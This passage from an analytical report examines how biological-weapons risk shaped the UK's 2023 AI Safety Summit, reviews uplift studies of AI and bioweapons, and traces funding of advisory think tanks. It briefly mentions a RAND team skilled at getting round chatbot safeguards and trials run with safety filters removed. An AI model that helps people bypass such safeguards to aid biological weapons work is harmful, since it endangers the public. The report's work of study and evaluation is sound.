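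Sunak's first example was consistent with the papers, but the intelligence-based assessment had ranked digital threats above it. He also left out most of the qualifications, including that the effect of current systems was limited and that nobody had shown they were better than a search engine. He said that people need not lose sleep over extinction and that some experts thought it would never happen, but he offered no similar reassurance about weapons.

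Sunak never explained the order of his list. He may have started with the danger that sounded most serious without requiring belief in superintelligence. A speechwriter could also simply have put the most striking example first.

Some journalists went further. The London business newspaper City AM reported on the scenarios in *No10* and wrote that researchers, "including UK intelligence experts", warned of terrorists trying to develop biological weapons with AI. That was an imagined event in one of the five scenarios, although the newspaper did tell readers that the scenarios were not government policy. The intelligence assessment itself, in the other annex, was more guarded.

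### Biology at Bletchley

On 1 November, participants discussed risks in four of the summit's eight roundtables. Canada's minister for innovation chaired the first, on misuse, where biosecurity shared the session with cybersecurity. The other three dealt with sudden leaps in capability, loss of control, and harm to society, including election disruption and inequality. Harm to society received a full session even though ministers had said other forums were better suited to it.

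The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a summary of the discussions, says the latest systems made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated people to carry out attacks, including cyber-attacks and the design of biological or chemical weapons. The summary treats the two kinds of attack together and gives no evidence for either. Its claim about biology goes further than the previous week's discussion paper, in which officials said it was unclear whether the models added anything to existing tools. The participants may have seen new evidence. In a statement republished by the parliamentary records website Parallel Parliament (2023), a junior minister told MPs on 9 November that demonstrations by the Frontier AI Taskforce had informed the summit, but did not say what the Taskforce showed.

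The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the European Union agreed, has one phrase on the subject. Its signatories were "especially concerned" by the risks of deliberate misuse and problems of control "in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology". They added that frontier AI might amplify disinformation, and that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". "Biotechnology" is a broader and less alarming term than Sunak's "biological weapons", and the declaration lists it after cybersecurity.

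In its closing statement as chair, the UK government reported that participants had found misuse, loss of control and leaps in capability "particularly pressing". The statement covers biological risks under misuse.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, wrote in *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 1* that biosecurity "stands out" as a common concern in international AI governance, and cited an executive order from the Biden administration as an example. American officials were thus considering the subject themselves at the same time, so not every government at the summit needed British advisers to raise it.

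### Who supplied the biology?

| Date in 2023 | Text or event | Place of biology among the dangers | Sources named for the biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 September | Aims of the summit | The only example | None |
| 25 September | Introduction to the summit | Beside cyber-attacks, under misuse | None |
| 25 October | Discussion paper | First of three kinds of misuse | Footnotes to American, Oxford and other researchers |
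| 25 October | Annex A, on future risks | In one of five scenarios | None for the scenario; a general list of contributors |
| 25 October | Annex B, on risks to 2025 | In the last of six listed risks | Intelligence assessments and unnamed experts |
| 26 October | Sunak's speech | First in his list | The papers, including the intelligence assessment |
| 1 November | Roundtable on misuse | Beside cyber-attacks | None |
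| 1 November | Bletchley Declaration | Beside cybersecurity, as "biotechnology" | None |

Only the discussion paper has footnotes that allow a detailed answer. Sixteen of them support the passage on biology and chemistry, and six of those cite a report on AI and the life sciences by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The report was still unpublished, so officials had presumably seen a draft or spoken to its authors. They relied on it for most of their general judgements, including that experts disagreed and that barriers to laboratory work remained. Other footnotes cite technical papers on AI in chemistry and protein design, and a classroom exercise by Soice and colleagues in which students without scientific training asked chatbots about pandemic pathogens.

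The passage cites Sandbrink in only one note, but he probably influenced it more than that suggests. Officials defined biological design tools, in Sandbrink's words, as systems that learn from biological data and "can help design new proteins or other biological agents". They also gave several of the same examples, observed as he had that the tools could so far produce only proteins with simple, single functions, and repeated his point that general-purpose models could make specialised tools more accessible. Like Sandbrink, they noted that the classroom exercise lacked a comparison group with only a search engine. He thought such a group would probably have done worse, but officials took no position on that.

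This is the best evidence in the public record that a British specialist's work shaped what the government wrote about AI and biology before the summit. The specialist, Sandbrink, gave his affiliation as Oxford's Nuffield Department of Medicine. The evidence meets the test of documented use, but it is harder to say whether the government's paper would have reached different conclusions without him, since the Nuclear Threat Initiative's report covered much of the same material.

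None of the sixteen notes cites CLTR or CSER. Elsewhere in the UK government's paper, officials twice cited the August briefing that CLTR's Jess Whittlestone wrote with Ardi Janjeva and others, both times in the passage on bias and fairness. In the passage on loss of control, they cited *Superintelligence* by Nick Bostrom, who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. So the paper cites the wider circle of advisers for their work on AI itself, but does not cite CLTR's biosecurity team.

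Eight outside experts reviewed the discussion paper, including Yoshua Bengio, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and Alexander Babuta of the Alan Turing Institute. All eight were known for work on AI, security or the safety of software, and none was a biosecurity specialist.

The UK government's acknowledgements in the first annex include Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield of CSER, Anton Korinek of GovAI and Janjeva, but nobody from CLTR. They also include the Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security and officials from GCHQ, the Ministry of Defence and the Home Office. Several doctors and a bioengineer are named, but none is listed as an expert on biological weapons. Any of the security officials could have supplied the sentence about terrorists, as could Avin or Belfield, whose centre had studied AI and biological risks for years.

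The second annex has no named authors. Its judgements on weapons probably came from intelligence staff and government scientists, who would know what terrorist groups had attempted, but the assessors also used published research and outside experts. They seem to have looked at the companies' products, since they remarked that safeguards were uneven. None of the sixteen notes in the discussion paper cites a company's safety tests for biological misuse, so any such results either reached officials privately or did not affect the text.

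Biological weapons may also have entered the government's case through the Taskforce, whose partner organisations covered biosecurity among other subjects. Their work may have gone into the demonstrations at Bletchley. If so, contractors influenced the summit without being cited in any footnote.

Nelson and Rose had one opportunity to speak to officials. The government's programme of events before the summit includes a Royal Society workshop on 25 October about AI risks across the sciences, and the government said the workshop's results would feed into planning. This may be the workshop that CLTR mentioned in its account of the summit period. If so, Nelson and Rose took part on the day the discussion paper came out, too late to change it but in time to inform the people preparing the roundtables.

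### Why biology suited a national security audience

Biological weapons may have helped officials to take frontier AI seriously because government already knew how to think about them. An attack with a pathogen was an established threat, covered by both the 2021 Integrated Review and the National Risk Register. Once somebody described AI as a new way to help an attacker, officials could ask the usual questions about who might attack, what they lacked and how to stop them. By contrast, nobody had seen a loss of control over AI, experts disputed whether it could happen, and no department had long experience of preventing it.

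Departments also had established responsibilities for biological weapons. In a written answer from January 2026 (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), the science minister Kanishka Narayan said that the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence manage the risks from these weapons, and that DSIT does not set the thresholds for danger in their areas. The answer came more than two years after the summit and from a different government, so it illustrates how the work is divided but does not show how anyone reasoned in 2023.

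The threat of biological weapons could also justify a public body to test AI models. Sunak told the Royal Society that "only governments can properly assess the risks to national security", and announced an AI Safety Institute in the same speech. A company can test whether its chatbot answers a dangerous question, but secret intelligence gives the state a better idea of who wants the answer and what they already know. The same reasoning applies to cyber-attacks, and Sunak did not single out biology when he made the argument.

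The texts give little support to the idea, often part of this argument, that ministers' memories of the recent pandemic played a role. Sunak did not mention Covid-19 in his speech, and he referred to pandemics only when he quoted the May statement on extinction. The discussion paper's passage on biology does not mention pandemics. Officials wrote about weapons, terrorists and laboratories, which are terms more typical of counter-terrorism than of public health.

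Cyber-attacks are another difficulty for the argument, because they too were an established threat with responsible agencies, and the government's assessors considered them more urgent. Officials could have made frontier AI a national security matter through cybersecurity alone. But biological weapons could cause mass casualties, which most cyber-attacks do not threaten, so they connected everyday misuse with the catastrophic risks that had prompted the summit. Rival states may also have found them easier to discuss, because a pathogen can harm any country, while many governments carry out cyber operations themselves.

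Ministers and civil servants said that AI might help people make biological weapons, but none is known to have said publicly that they chose the example to persuade security colleagues, or that it had persuaded them. The idea that biology made AI risk easier for these officials to understand is an inference from the texts and from how government divides its work. Ministers and civil servants could also have emphasised biology simply because they believed the danger was real, perhaps based on classified evidence.

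Sunak had announced the summit before ministers used biosecurity to illustrate its purpose. On the published record, therefore, the threat of biological weapons helped to define and justify a summit that the government had already decided to hold. Someone could have warned Sunak privately about biology in the spring, but there is no public evidence of this.

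## How strong was the evidence for the biological risk?

The public evidence for the 2023 warnings was thin, although there were good reasons to prepare. When the Bletchley summit opened, nobody had published a scored comparison between people planning a biological attack with a chatbot and people using only the internet. The first such comparison appeared in January 2024 and found no meaningful difference. AI models have since become far better at answering biology questions, and novices who use them write better laboratory plans. But in the largest laboratory trial so far, run in 2025, access to AI did not significantly increase the number of novices who finished the work.

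### What anyone had measured by November 2023

The main published experiment with ordinary users, a classroom exercise by Soice and colleagues, had no comparison group, so it could not measure uplift.

Most of the rest was expert judgement, from Sandbrink, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the government's intelligence staff.

RAND, an American research organisation, counted only 36 attacks with a biological weapon among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, or about 1 in 5,800. The median death toll was zero. These figures are hard to interpret because they don't show why biological attacks are rare. If attackers rarely choose biology because they lack the skill, AI that supplies it could matter a great deal, but it would matter much less if few people want to carry out such attacks or if they cannot get the materials.

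In October 2023, CLTR's Nelson and Rose warned that people could overstate the threat as well as overlook it.

### RAND's comparison

RAND tested chatbots available in the summer of 2023. In a preliminary report that October, its researchers said the chatbots had not given explicit instructions for making a weapon but had offered guidance that could help with planning. The researchers had not yet published scores for teams working with and without a chatbot.

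Mouton, Lucas and Guest published the full result in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* in January 2024. They had 12 teams of three researchers play attackers in four imaginary scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had a chatbot. The teams had seven weeks to write a plan, and each member could work on it for up to 80 hours.

Eight experts, half in biology and half in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They met to discuss their disagreements before giving final scores. Mouton and colleagues then combined the biological score *B* and the operational score *O* into a single measure:

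viability = √(*B* × *O*)

This formula penalises a plan that is strong in only one respect. Scores of 9 and 1 give a viability of 3, whereas an ordinary average would give 5.

The teams with only internet access averaged 3.52, and those with a chatbot averaged 3.30. Chance could easily explain the gap, because one at least that large would turn up about 64 per cent of the time if chatbots made no difference. None of the plans was good enough to form the basis of an effective attack.

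The study compared only eight plans with four, too few to rule out a modest effect. The choice of team members seemed to matter more than the chatbot. Of three teams outside the main comparison, two knew little about biology or chatbots, and they came last and third from last among all 15. The third team, made up of people skilled at getting round chatbots' safeguards, scored highest, although fewer experts judged its plan and those experts skipped the discussion that had lowered other teams' scores. Its members owed their success in biology mainly to careful reading of published research.

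One of the two chatbots refused many requests, so RAND was partly testing that chatbot's safeguards. Mouton and colleagues did not estimate how far the models fell short of being useful to an attacker, and they advised continued monitoring.

### Did the claims run ahead of the evidence?

In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024), Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the published research and concluded that popular concerns about AI and biology were "not supported by the available scientific evidence". They cited the Bletchley summit as one example of official attention to the subject.

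They first pointed to the lack of measured uplift. RAND had found none, and neither had OpenAI in a 2024 test of GPT-4 with 50 biologists and 50 students. Anthropic had reported "minor uplift" from its Claude 3 model, but without enough detail to show whether the effect was statistically significant. Gryphon Scientific, a contractor, had taken part in all three studies.

Peppin and colleagues pointed out that an attacker with the right information must still get materials and equipment, do skilled laboratory work and release the result. They knew of no experiment that linked better information from a chatbot to success at those later stages. They considered specialised biological tools too limited to pose much danger yet, and wanted researchers to study the whole chain of steps. The critics took their description of that chain, which was their main analytical tool, from a 2020 paper co-written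 by Nelson, one of CLTR's own biosecurity specialists.

Four of the 13 authors worked for the AI developers Cohere and Mistral, which had an interest in how governments regulated models, but most worked at universities or independent institutes. Their review is persuasive about the weakness of the evidence, but less so in concluding that current chatbots do not meaningfully increase the risk, because small studies can miss a real effect.

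Some biosecurity specialists also doubted that comparing chatbots with a search engine showed much about the risk. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, an American biosecurity non-profit, said in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that there was a "pretty stark qualitative difference" between asking one question and trying to piece the information together yourself. His claim is plausible, but an experiment could test it.

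The more important reply came from a researcher who had worked on the 2025 laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models. The researcher argued that companies should start building safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need, because building and refining them takes months. On this view, companies need less evidence to start developing a safeguard than to rely on it. The advice was for companies, but it applies equally to a government that had to recruit scientists and design tests before it could judge any model.

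Peppin and colleagues did not oppose that kind of preparation, since they also asked for better threat models and more rigorous tests. The two sides disagreed mainly about how much attention and regulation the biological risk deserved in the meantime.

### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported the first large test of what people could do in hands-on biology work. Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, ran the trial from June to August 2025. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which advised on the design but did not control it.

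The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and randomly gave 77 of them access to leading AI models as well as the internet. The other 76 had the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that companies use to block dangerous biological requests. Over eight weeks and without human guidance, participants attempted five tasks modelled on the work of producing a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

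The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the AI users did (5.2 per cent), compared with five people in the other group (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant.

Other measures favoured AI. AI users had higher success rates in four of the five tasks and got further at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. Under the assumptions of their statistical model, there was a 95 per cent probability that the true figure lay between 0.74, a reduction of about a quarter, and 2.62, and a probability of about 85 per cent that AI helped at all.

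Few people finished, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Participants who used AI came to think it less helpful as the weeks passed, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as the most useful resource.

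Experts and experienced forecasters overestimated both the novices and the help AI would give them, predicting that 12 per cent would finish without AI and 27 per cent with it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters also judged that if AI multiplied success by five in a future trial, an outbreak caused by people would be twice as likely. They therefore did not expect success in a laboratory to translate fully into danger outside it.

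### Bad hands or bad advice?

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 6 November 2026) challenged many readers' view that the trial proved laboratory skill is hard to learn from text. It followed a review of the participants' conversations with the models by researchers from SecureBio and RAND.

One task began with decisions that people could make entirely at a computer. Hong and colleagues had recorded that 56 of the 60 AI users who reached that point chose correctly. Rodriguez and colleagues found from the participants' notebooks that only 29 had gone on to use an approach that could have worked. Twelve of those 29 (41 per cent) succeeded. The models had often given wrong advice, so lack of manual skill only partly explained the failures.

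Models from 2026 no longer made several of the same mistakes, and Rodriguez and colleagues thought a new trial might find more uplift. This is reasonable, but better answers at a computer may not produce the same improvement in a laboratory. The 41 per cent figure may also overstate the novices' ability, because those who made the right choices could have been the more capable ones.

Nine days earlier, Mak and other SecureBio colleagues had gone further, arguing in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) that society should not rely on inexperience in the laboratory as a security strategy. The trial gives them some support, because more than half of the participants without AI learned to grow cells, which specialists had expected to be difficult. But only about one in 17 of all participants completed the core sequence.

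### What the government and the companies found

The AI Security Institute (AISI), the successor to the Frontier AI Taskforce, has reported more uplift than Hong and colleagues, mostly on written work. AISI published its first public overview, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, on 18 December 2025, after two years of testing (UK government, *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025). It reported that models passed its baseline for biologists with doctorates in early 2024 and have since exceeded it by up to 60 per cent. Non-experts who used AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible virology protocol, compared with people using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

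Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as making success "almost five times more likely", which overstates the result because the 4.7 figure compares odds, the ratio of successes to failures, rather than success rates. If 20 per cent of the internet group had succeeded, for example, 4.7 times the odds would mean a success rate of about 54 per cent with AI, which is 2.7 times as high.

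AISI also said that in its internal studies "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" with access to AI. This appears to conflict with the Active Site trial, but AISI said only that it hoped to publish more of its laboratory results later. Its blog listed no further study of novices by late October 2026. AISI's newest biological work, published on 26 October, concerned specialised tools. In one test, removing dangerous data before training was an effective safeguard for open protein models, but further training might undo it.

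According to the Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their precautions in 2025 because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific background develop biological weapons. Anthropic placed Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of protections, partly because of its own trials. In one trial, listed in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), participants did 2.53 times as well with Opus 4 and 1.70 times as well with Sonnet 4, a smaller model.

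These classifications are weaker evidence than they may sound. A company that cannot rule out a danger has not shown that the danger exists. Each company also sets its own threshold and usually runs its own tests.

A newer trial adds little evidence. In the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), the AI company Reflection compared how much its Beam model and a competitor's helped novices. Nine of the ten people using Beam scored zero for their written plans, as did eight of the ten using the other model. The company did no laboratory validation and said the result was not statistically significant.

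### Why the tests disagree

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent test done at a computer, in which 57 novices attempted questions and programming problems in biology. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. Of the AI users, 89.6 per cent said that safeguards had caused them little difficulty. Hong and colleagues tested models of about the same generation in the laboratory and found no significant difference between people with and without AI.

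| Test | Who took part | What they had to do | Result with AI, compared with the internet alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 12 teams of three | Write an attack plan | 3.30 against 3.52 out of 9, not significant |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Answer questions and solve problems at a computer | 4.16 times as accurate |
| AISI | Non-experts | Write a laboratory protocol | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible one |
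| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Carry out laboratory tasks | 5.2 against 6.6 per cent finished, not significant |

These results can all be right, because the tests measure different things. In a knowledge test, the model answers a precise question written by an expert, whereas a novice using a model has to work out what to ask and notice when the answer is wrong. On one virology test, experts scored an average of 22 per cent and novices with AI 28 per cent, while the latest models working alone scored between 55 and 61 per cent. Some of the gap between the novices and the models comes from comparing different models, but Zhang and colleagues also found that models often did better without their human partners.

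A planning exercise involves people using the model, but it produces only a document. AISI confirmed in a laboratory that some AI-written protocols could work, but this does not mean that the people who asked for them could have carried them out. RAND found that scores also depend on who the planners are and how often the model refuses to help.

A laboratory trial is closer to reality, but slow and expensive. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running. The organisers supplied equipment and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain, which could make the work look easier than it is. But participants had limited hours and only brief training in using AI, so a determined person might get more help from it. METR's author did not know whether the trial overstated or understated the risk overall.

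Most of these studies concern novices, who have the most to learn. Help from AI may matter more for trained biologists. In a 2026 trial by Anthropic, people with doctorates in biology scored 0.64 out of 1 on a planning task with its Claude Mythos Preview model and 0.37 without it, though none of their plans was fully workable. METR expects laboratory trials with expert teams to be much harder to run.

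### How the 2023 warnings look now

The more careful official statements fit what researchers later measured. In October 2023, officials called the effect of existing models on biological security "still limited", and the government's intelligence-based assessment was that any increase in risk would come mostly after 2025.

Sunak's claim that AI "could make it easier" to build such weapons is harder to judge because he gave no date. It was reasonable as a claim about future systems, but nothing published then or since shows that it was true of the chatbots of 2023. The summary of the Bletchley discussions went further and said that the latest systems already made attacks "slightly easier" for less sophisticated people. RAND's least experienced teams had chatbots and still produced some of the worst plans. RAND's test could have missed a slight effect, and officials may have seen secret evidence,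 but the public record does not support the summary's claim.

The government's decision to prepare before there was a convincing trial looks sound, because the possible harm was very large, models were improving quickly, and building a team able to test them would take years. Models overtook AISI's expert baseline within months of the summit. By early 2025 one model outperformed 94 per cent of virologists at solving laboratory problems in their own specialities. If the government had waited for a convincing trial, it would have been hiring its first testers at about that time.

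But the need to prepare did not justify every policy. A plausible danger and a way to learn more about it were enough to justify a public testing institute, which Sunak announced before the summit. Restrictions on research or on the release of models would have needed stronger evidence, because they have drawbacks even if the danger never appears. The specialists' overestimate of AI's help in the 2025 trial is also a reason for caution about the expert judgement on which much of the 2023 case relied. The evidence also did not support putting biological weapons ahead of cyber-attacks, as Sunak did in his speech. His government's assessors had ranked cyber-attacks higher.

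## Who paid for the advice, and what do its critics say?

Much of the 2023 case about frontier AI rested on expert judgement, so critics asked who the experts were and who paid them. The largest known backer of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) before the summit was Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype, co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and invested early in Anthropic. Critics complained that advisers like CLTR drew attention away from present harms, came from a small circle, placed their own people in government and worked too closely with AI companies. Nearly all of this criticism concerned AI rather than pandemics, although the same donors paid for CLTR's work on both.

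### The money

In September 2023 Laurie Clarke of Politico named the Survival and Flourishing Fund as CLTR's main funder, and the published grants support her claim. The fund assesses applications from organisations concerned with the long-term survival of sentient life, and wealthy donors pay for the grants. In its announcement for the second half of that year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) described Tallinn as its largest donor and explained how it chooses recipients. Six assessors estimate how much good extra money would do at each applicant, an algorithm turns their estimates into proposed grants, and the donors make the final adjustments. The method favours applicants that at least one assessor is excited about, so a recipient may not have had the whole panel's support.

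CLTR is easy to miss in these lists because its company name is Alpenglow Group Limited. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) uses only that name, and lists the Centre for Effective Altruism as the charity that received the money on its behalf. Tallinn gave Alpenglow $908,000 in another of the fund's rounds, bringing the two grants to about $1.8 million. According to *Centre for Long-Term Resilience*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, CLTR had received over $2.8 million through the fund by June 2022, so there must have been at least one other grant. The entry also records more than £1 million from a private foundation and $100,000 from the EA Infrastructure Fund.

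The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023), which covers the first half of 2023, does not list CLTR, though it lists a different organisation with a similar name, the Center on Long-Term Risk. In the second half, the fund recommended that Tallinn give CLTR $60,000, but CLTR had already been awarded a "speculation grant" of $577,000, an advance on the fund's recommendation. Under the fund's rules, the larger sum replaces the smaller one. Tallinn gave another $226,500 through a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants.

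The rest came from the Future of Life Institute, the American non-profit behind the pause letter. Tallinn also co-founded the institute. Its *Centre for Long-Term Resilience (Alpenglow Group Limited)* (2023) records the grant and is dated 6 December, five weeks after the summit. Open Philanthropy's *The Centre for Long-Term Resilience* (2024) describes the largest grant so far, £4 million over three years, with an offer to match up to £3 million more that CLTR raised elsewhere.

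| Date | Donor | Amount for CLTR | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2021 | Tallinn | $885,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Second half of 2023 | Tallinn, through Lightspeed Grants | $226,500 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Second half of 2023 | Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $577,000 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Second half of 2023 | Future of Life Institute | $769,000 | Future of Life Institute |
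| August 2024 | Open Philanthropy | £4 million over three years | Open Philanthropy |

The three grants from late 2023 total about $1.57 million. Some of that money probably arrived too late to pay for advice before the summit, so CLTR must have relied at least partly on earlier grants when it briefed No 10 that summer. The 2021, 2023 and 2024 grants were all for general support, which left CLTR free to choose its own projects. But an organisation that depends on general support needs its donors to renew it, so a donor can influence the organisation without asking for anything.

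CSER received much less from the same source, just over $200,000 by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk*, which names Tallinn, the philosopher Huw Price and the astronomer Martin Rees as CSER's founders. CSER is in neither of the fund's 2023 lists. As part of Cambridge University, it had other ways to raise money, but its *Support us* page says its work would be impossible without donors. According to CSER, one early donor worked in finance and belonged to 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers advice organisation.

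### Effective altruism and longtermism

The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Trustees' report* (2022) defines effective altruism as a community devoted to "using evidence and reasoning to benefit others as much as possible". Many of its members give to global health or animal welfare. Longtermists, a group that overlaps with effective altruists, believe that people in the far future matter too, and that there could be so many of them that preventing human extinction should be a priority today.

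This reasoning leads donors to support work on AI and pandemics together. In August 2023, for example, the Longtermism Fund (2023) listed misaligned AI, pandemics and nuclear war among the risks it wanted to reduce. Open Philanthropy filed its grant to CLTR under both biosecurity and AI. A person can worry about either danger without being a longtermist, since a severe pandemic would kill people alive now.

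Some critics treated the money as the main explanation for government policy. spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI* (2023), a polemic in an online magazine, claimed that "the weirdos have captured Westminster" and that billionaires had bought respectability for fringe ideas. It named Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency fraudster. The grants do show that donors helped to build organisations that might otherwise have been tiny or absent. But donors had been doing this for years before Sunak changed course, so the money cannot explain why he did so in spring 2023. CLTR's main known donor before the summit was Tallinn. Open Philanthropy, which Moskovitz largely finances, made its grant to CLTR nine months after the summit.

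### Present harms

Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute argued that the focus on superintelligence distracted government from harm AI was already doing. Her complaint had some basis, since ministers left bias, misinformation and mass automation out of the summit's stated scope.

CLTR replied that it is independent and works on both near-term and long-term risks. Its EA Forum entry supports the second claim, because the AI risks listed there include unethical uses and broader effects on the economy and society. Jess Whittlestone had also said that the focus on extreme risks might have gone too far. Aitken's objection therefore fits ministers' choices better than CLTR's stated aims, although CLTR's best-known contribution before the summit, the July paper on frontier regulation, was about severe dangers.

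Her argument depends on whether attention to one kind of risk reduces attention to the other. In March 2023, before extreme risk became a priority, ministers decided to leave bias and similar problems to existing regulators, with no new law at first. The advisers' warnings therefore did not cause that decision. The summit may have made the decision easier to keep, because hosting other countries to discuss AI safety can make a government look as if it is dealing with all of AI's risks. Her case would be much stronger with evidence that ministers dropped or delayed a measure against present harms for the sake of frontier AI.

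The government ranked cyber-attacks and fraud, which were already happening, above weapons, and this complicates the dispute. A minister who followed that ranking would have spent more time on some present harms while still making the national security argument.

### A small circle

Jack Stilgoe, who studies science and technology policy at University College London, objected that government was listening to too narrow a group. The grant lists support his objection more strongly than the overlapping job titles do. Jaan Tallinn and the Future of Life Institute were the two donors in both of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 rounds. In the first round, the fund recommended $3.2 million for ARC Evals, and its awards to GovAI came to $315,000. In the second, Tallinn supported the Center for AI Safety. SCAI's *Jaan Tallinn* (2023), a conference biography, lists him as a member of the center's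 board. By September 2023, ARC Evals and the Center for AI Safety were also partners of the Frontier AI Taskforce.

The circle also included some of the people who assessed grants. Beth Barnes was one of the fund's six assessors in late 2021 and later led ARC Evals. There is nothing improper in that, and a new field has few people who can judge its research. But because of these ties, similar advice from several of these bodies gave an official less independent confirmation than the same advice from unconnected organisations would have.

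Shared donors are not evidence that anyone changed their views for money. Donors tend to choose groups that already agree with them, and these recipients did not all want the same thing. For example, the Future of Life Institute wanted a pause in training, while the July paper proposed regulation. The institute also lobbied on its own behalf. Its *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* (2023) proposed a declaration on AI safety and a plan for what should follow.

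The Trades Union Congress and the Ada Lovelace Institute also attended the August roundtable, which the government could cite as evidence that it had consulted more widely. Their attendance weakens the charge that critics had no access, but it does not resolve Stilgoe's concern about balance, because an organisation gains much less influence from attending one roundtable than from helping to draft a guide or having someone in a regular job in the department.

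In a statement of shared values, researchers from CSER and elsewhere wrote that those who lead efforts against such threats must maintain "high standards of openness and accountability in process, evidence, and reasoning". People in the field mostly met their own standard on funding, because anyone can look up the grants, although only three of the six assessors in each of the 2021 and early 2023 rounds agreed to be named. Their contacts with government are harder to trace.

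### Advisers inside the department

Luke Kemp of CSER argued that secondments compromise an organisation's independence. His view deserves attention partly because he was criticising his own field. Whittlestone's one day a week at DSIT was not an isolated arrangement, since the EA Forum entry lists expert placements in government as part of CLTR's work.

An adviser in the department can promote the policies her employer is campaigning for, with better access than its rivals have. The employer may also become reluctant to criticise a department where one of its staff works. After the summit, CLTR said publicly that government should tell companies what safe development required rather than leave that to them, which is a little evidence against such reluctance.

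Whittlestone argued that government needed more independent experts to make it less vulnerable to capture by companies. This is a good argument for bringing in outsiders, because officials who cannot judge a safety test themselves have to trust the firm that ran it. In 2023 the firms employed most of the people who understood the tests.

Kemp and Whittlestone seem to have been worried about different kinds of dependence. A think tank researcher does not work for an AI company, so she can question its claims more freely than its own staff can. But her employer still has policies to promote and donors to satisfy. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Annual Report 2022* calls the organisation an "independent think tank" based "in the heart of Whitehall", and both its independence and its closeness to government matter here. Recruiting permanent civil servants would avoid much of the conflict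 of interest, but it takes longer and government pays less than the companies do. A short secondment is easier to defend if the department publishes who pays for it, what the secondee works on, and which decisions she must stay out of.

### Too close to the companies?

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the firms it is supposed to control. The July 2023 paper raised this suspicion because half of its lead authors worked for OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Licensing is a well-known route to capture because a large company can afford the lawyers and tests that a licence requires, while a small competitor may not be able to.

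Tallinn also had a financial interest, because he had invested in Anthropic, one of the companies the proposed rules would cover. He paid for much of the work of CLTR, a think tank that advised on those rules. But he also signed the pause letter, and a pause would have held back Anthropic too. His known actions do not suggest that he was simply protecting an investment, although officials should still have known about it when they took CLTR's advice.

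Ministers also adopted neither the licences nor the supervisory authority that the July paper had proposed. That suited the companies, but CLTR had wanted more. If the companies captured British policy in 2023, they probably did so less through the advisers than through direct meetings with Sunak and Donelan and through the government's need for their cooperation to test models.

In *Code Dependency*, Shearer and Davies (2025) described the language on AI of the Labour government that took office in 2024 as "bullish and deferential". They warned that its approach could reinforce the monopolies of large technology companies, and called for wider access to the technology, independent research and different forms of ownership. Labour's AI plan of January 2025 was mainly about growth. A government can therefore defer to AI companies without saying much about extinction. The advisers' focus on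 extreme risk is at most part of the reason Britain deferred to them.

The government denied that effective altruism had shaped its policy. This is believable as a claim about motives, because ChatGPT, the public warnings and Sunak's own ambitions gave him enough reason to act. It is less convincing as a claim that the movement had no role. Matt Clifford appealed to effective altruists that June to join the government, which suggests that at least some people around Sunak wanted the movement's expertise, whatever they thought of its philosophy.

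### Why the pandemic work escaped

The objections from Aitken, Stilgoe, Kemp and the spiked article were about AI policy. Yet CLTR and CSER had advised on the Biological Security Strategy only months earlier, with support from some of the same donors. The Center for Global Development criticised that strategy, but did not suggest that a philosophical movement or its donors had captured it.

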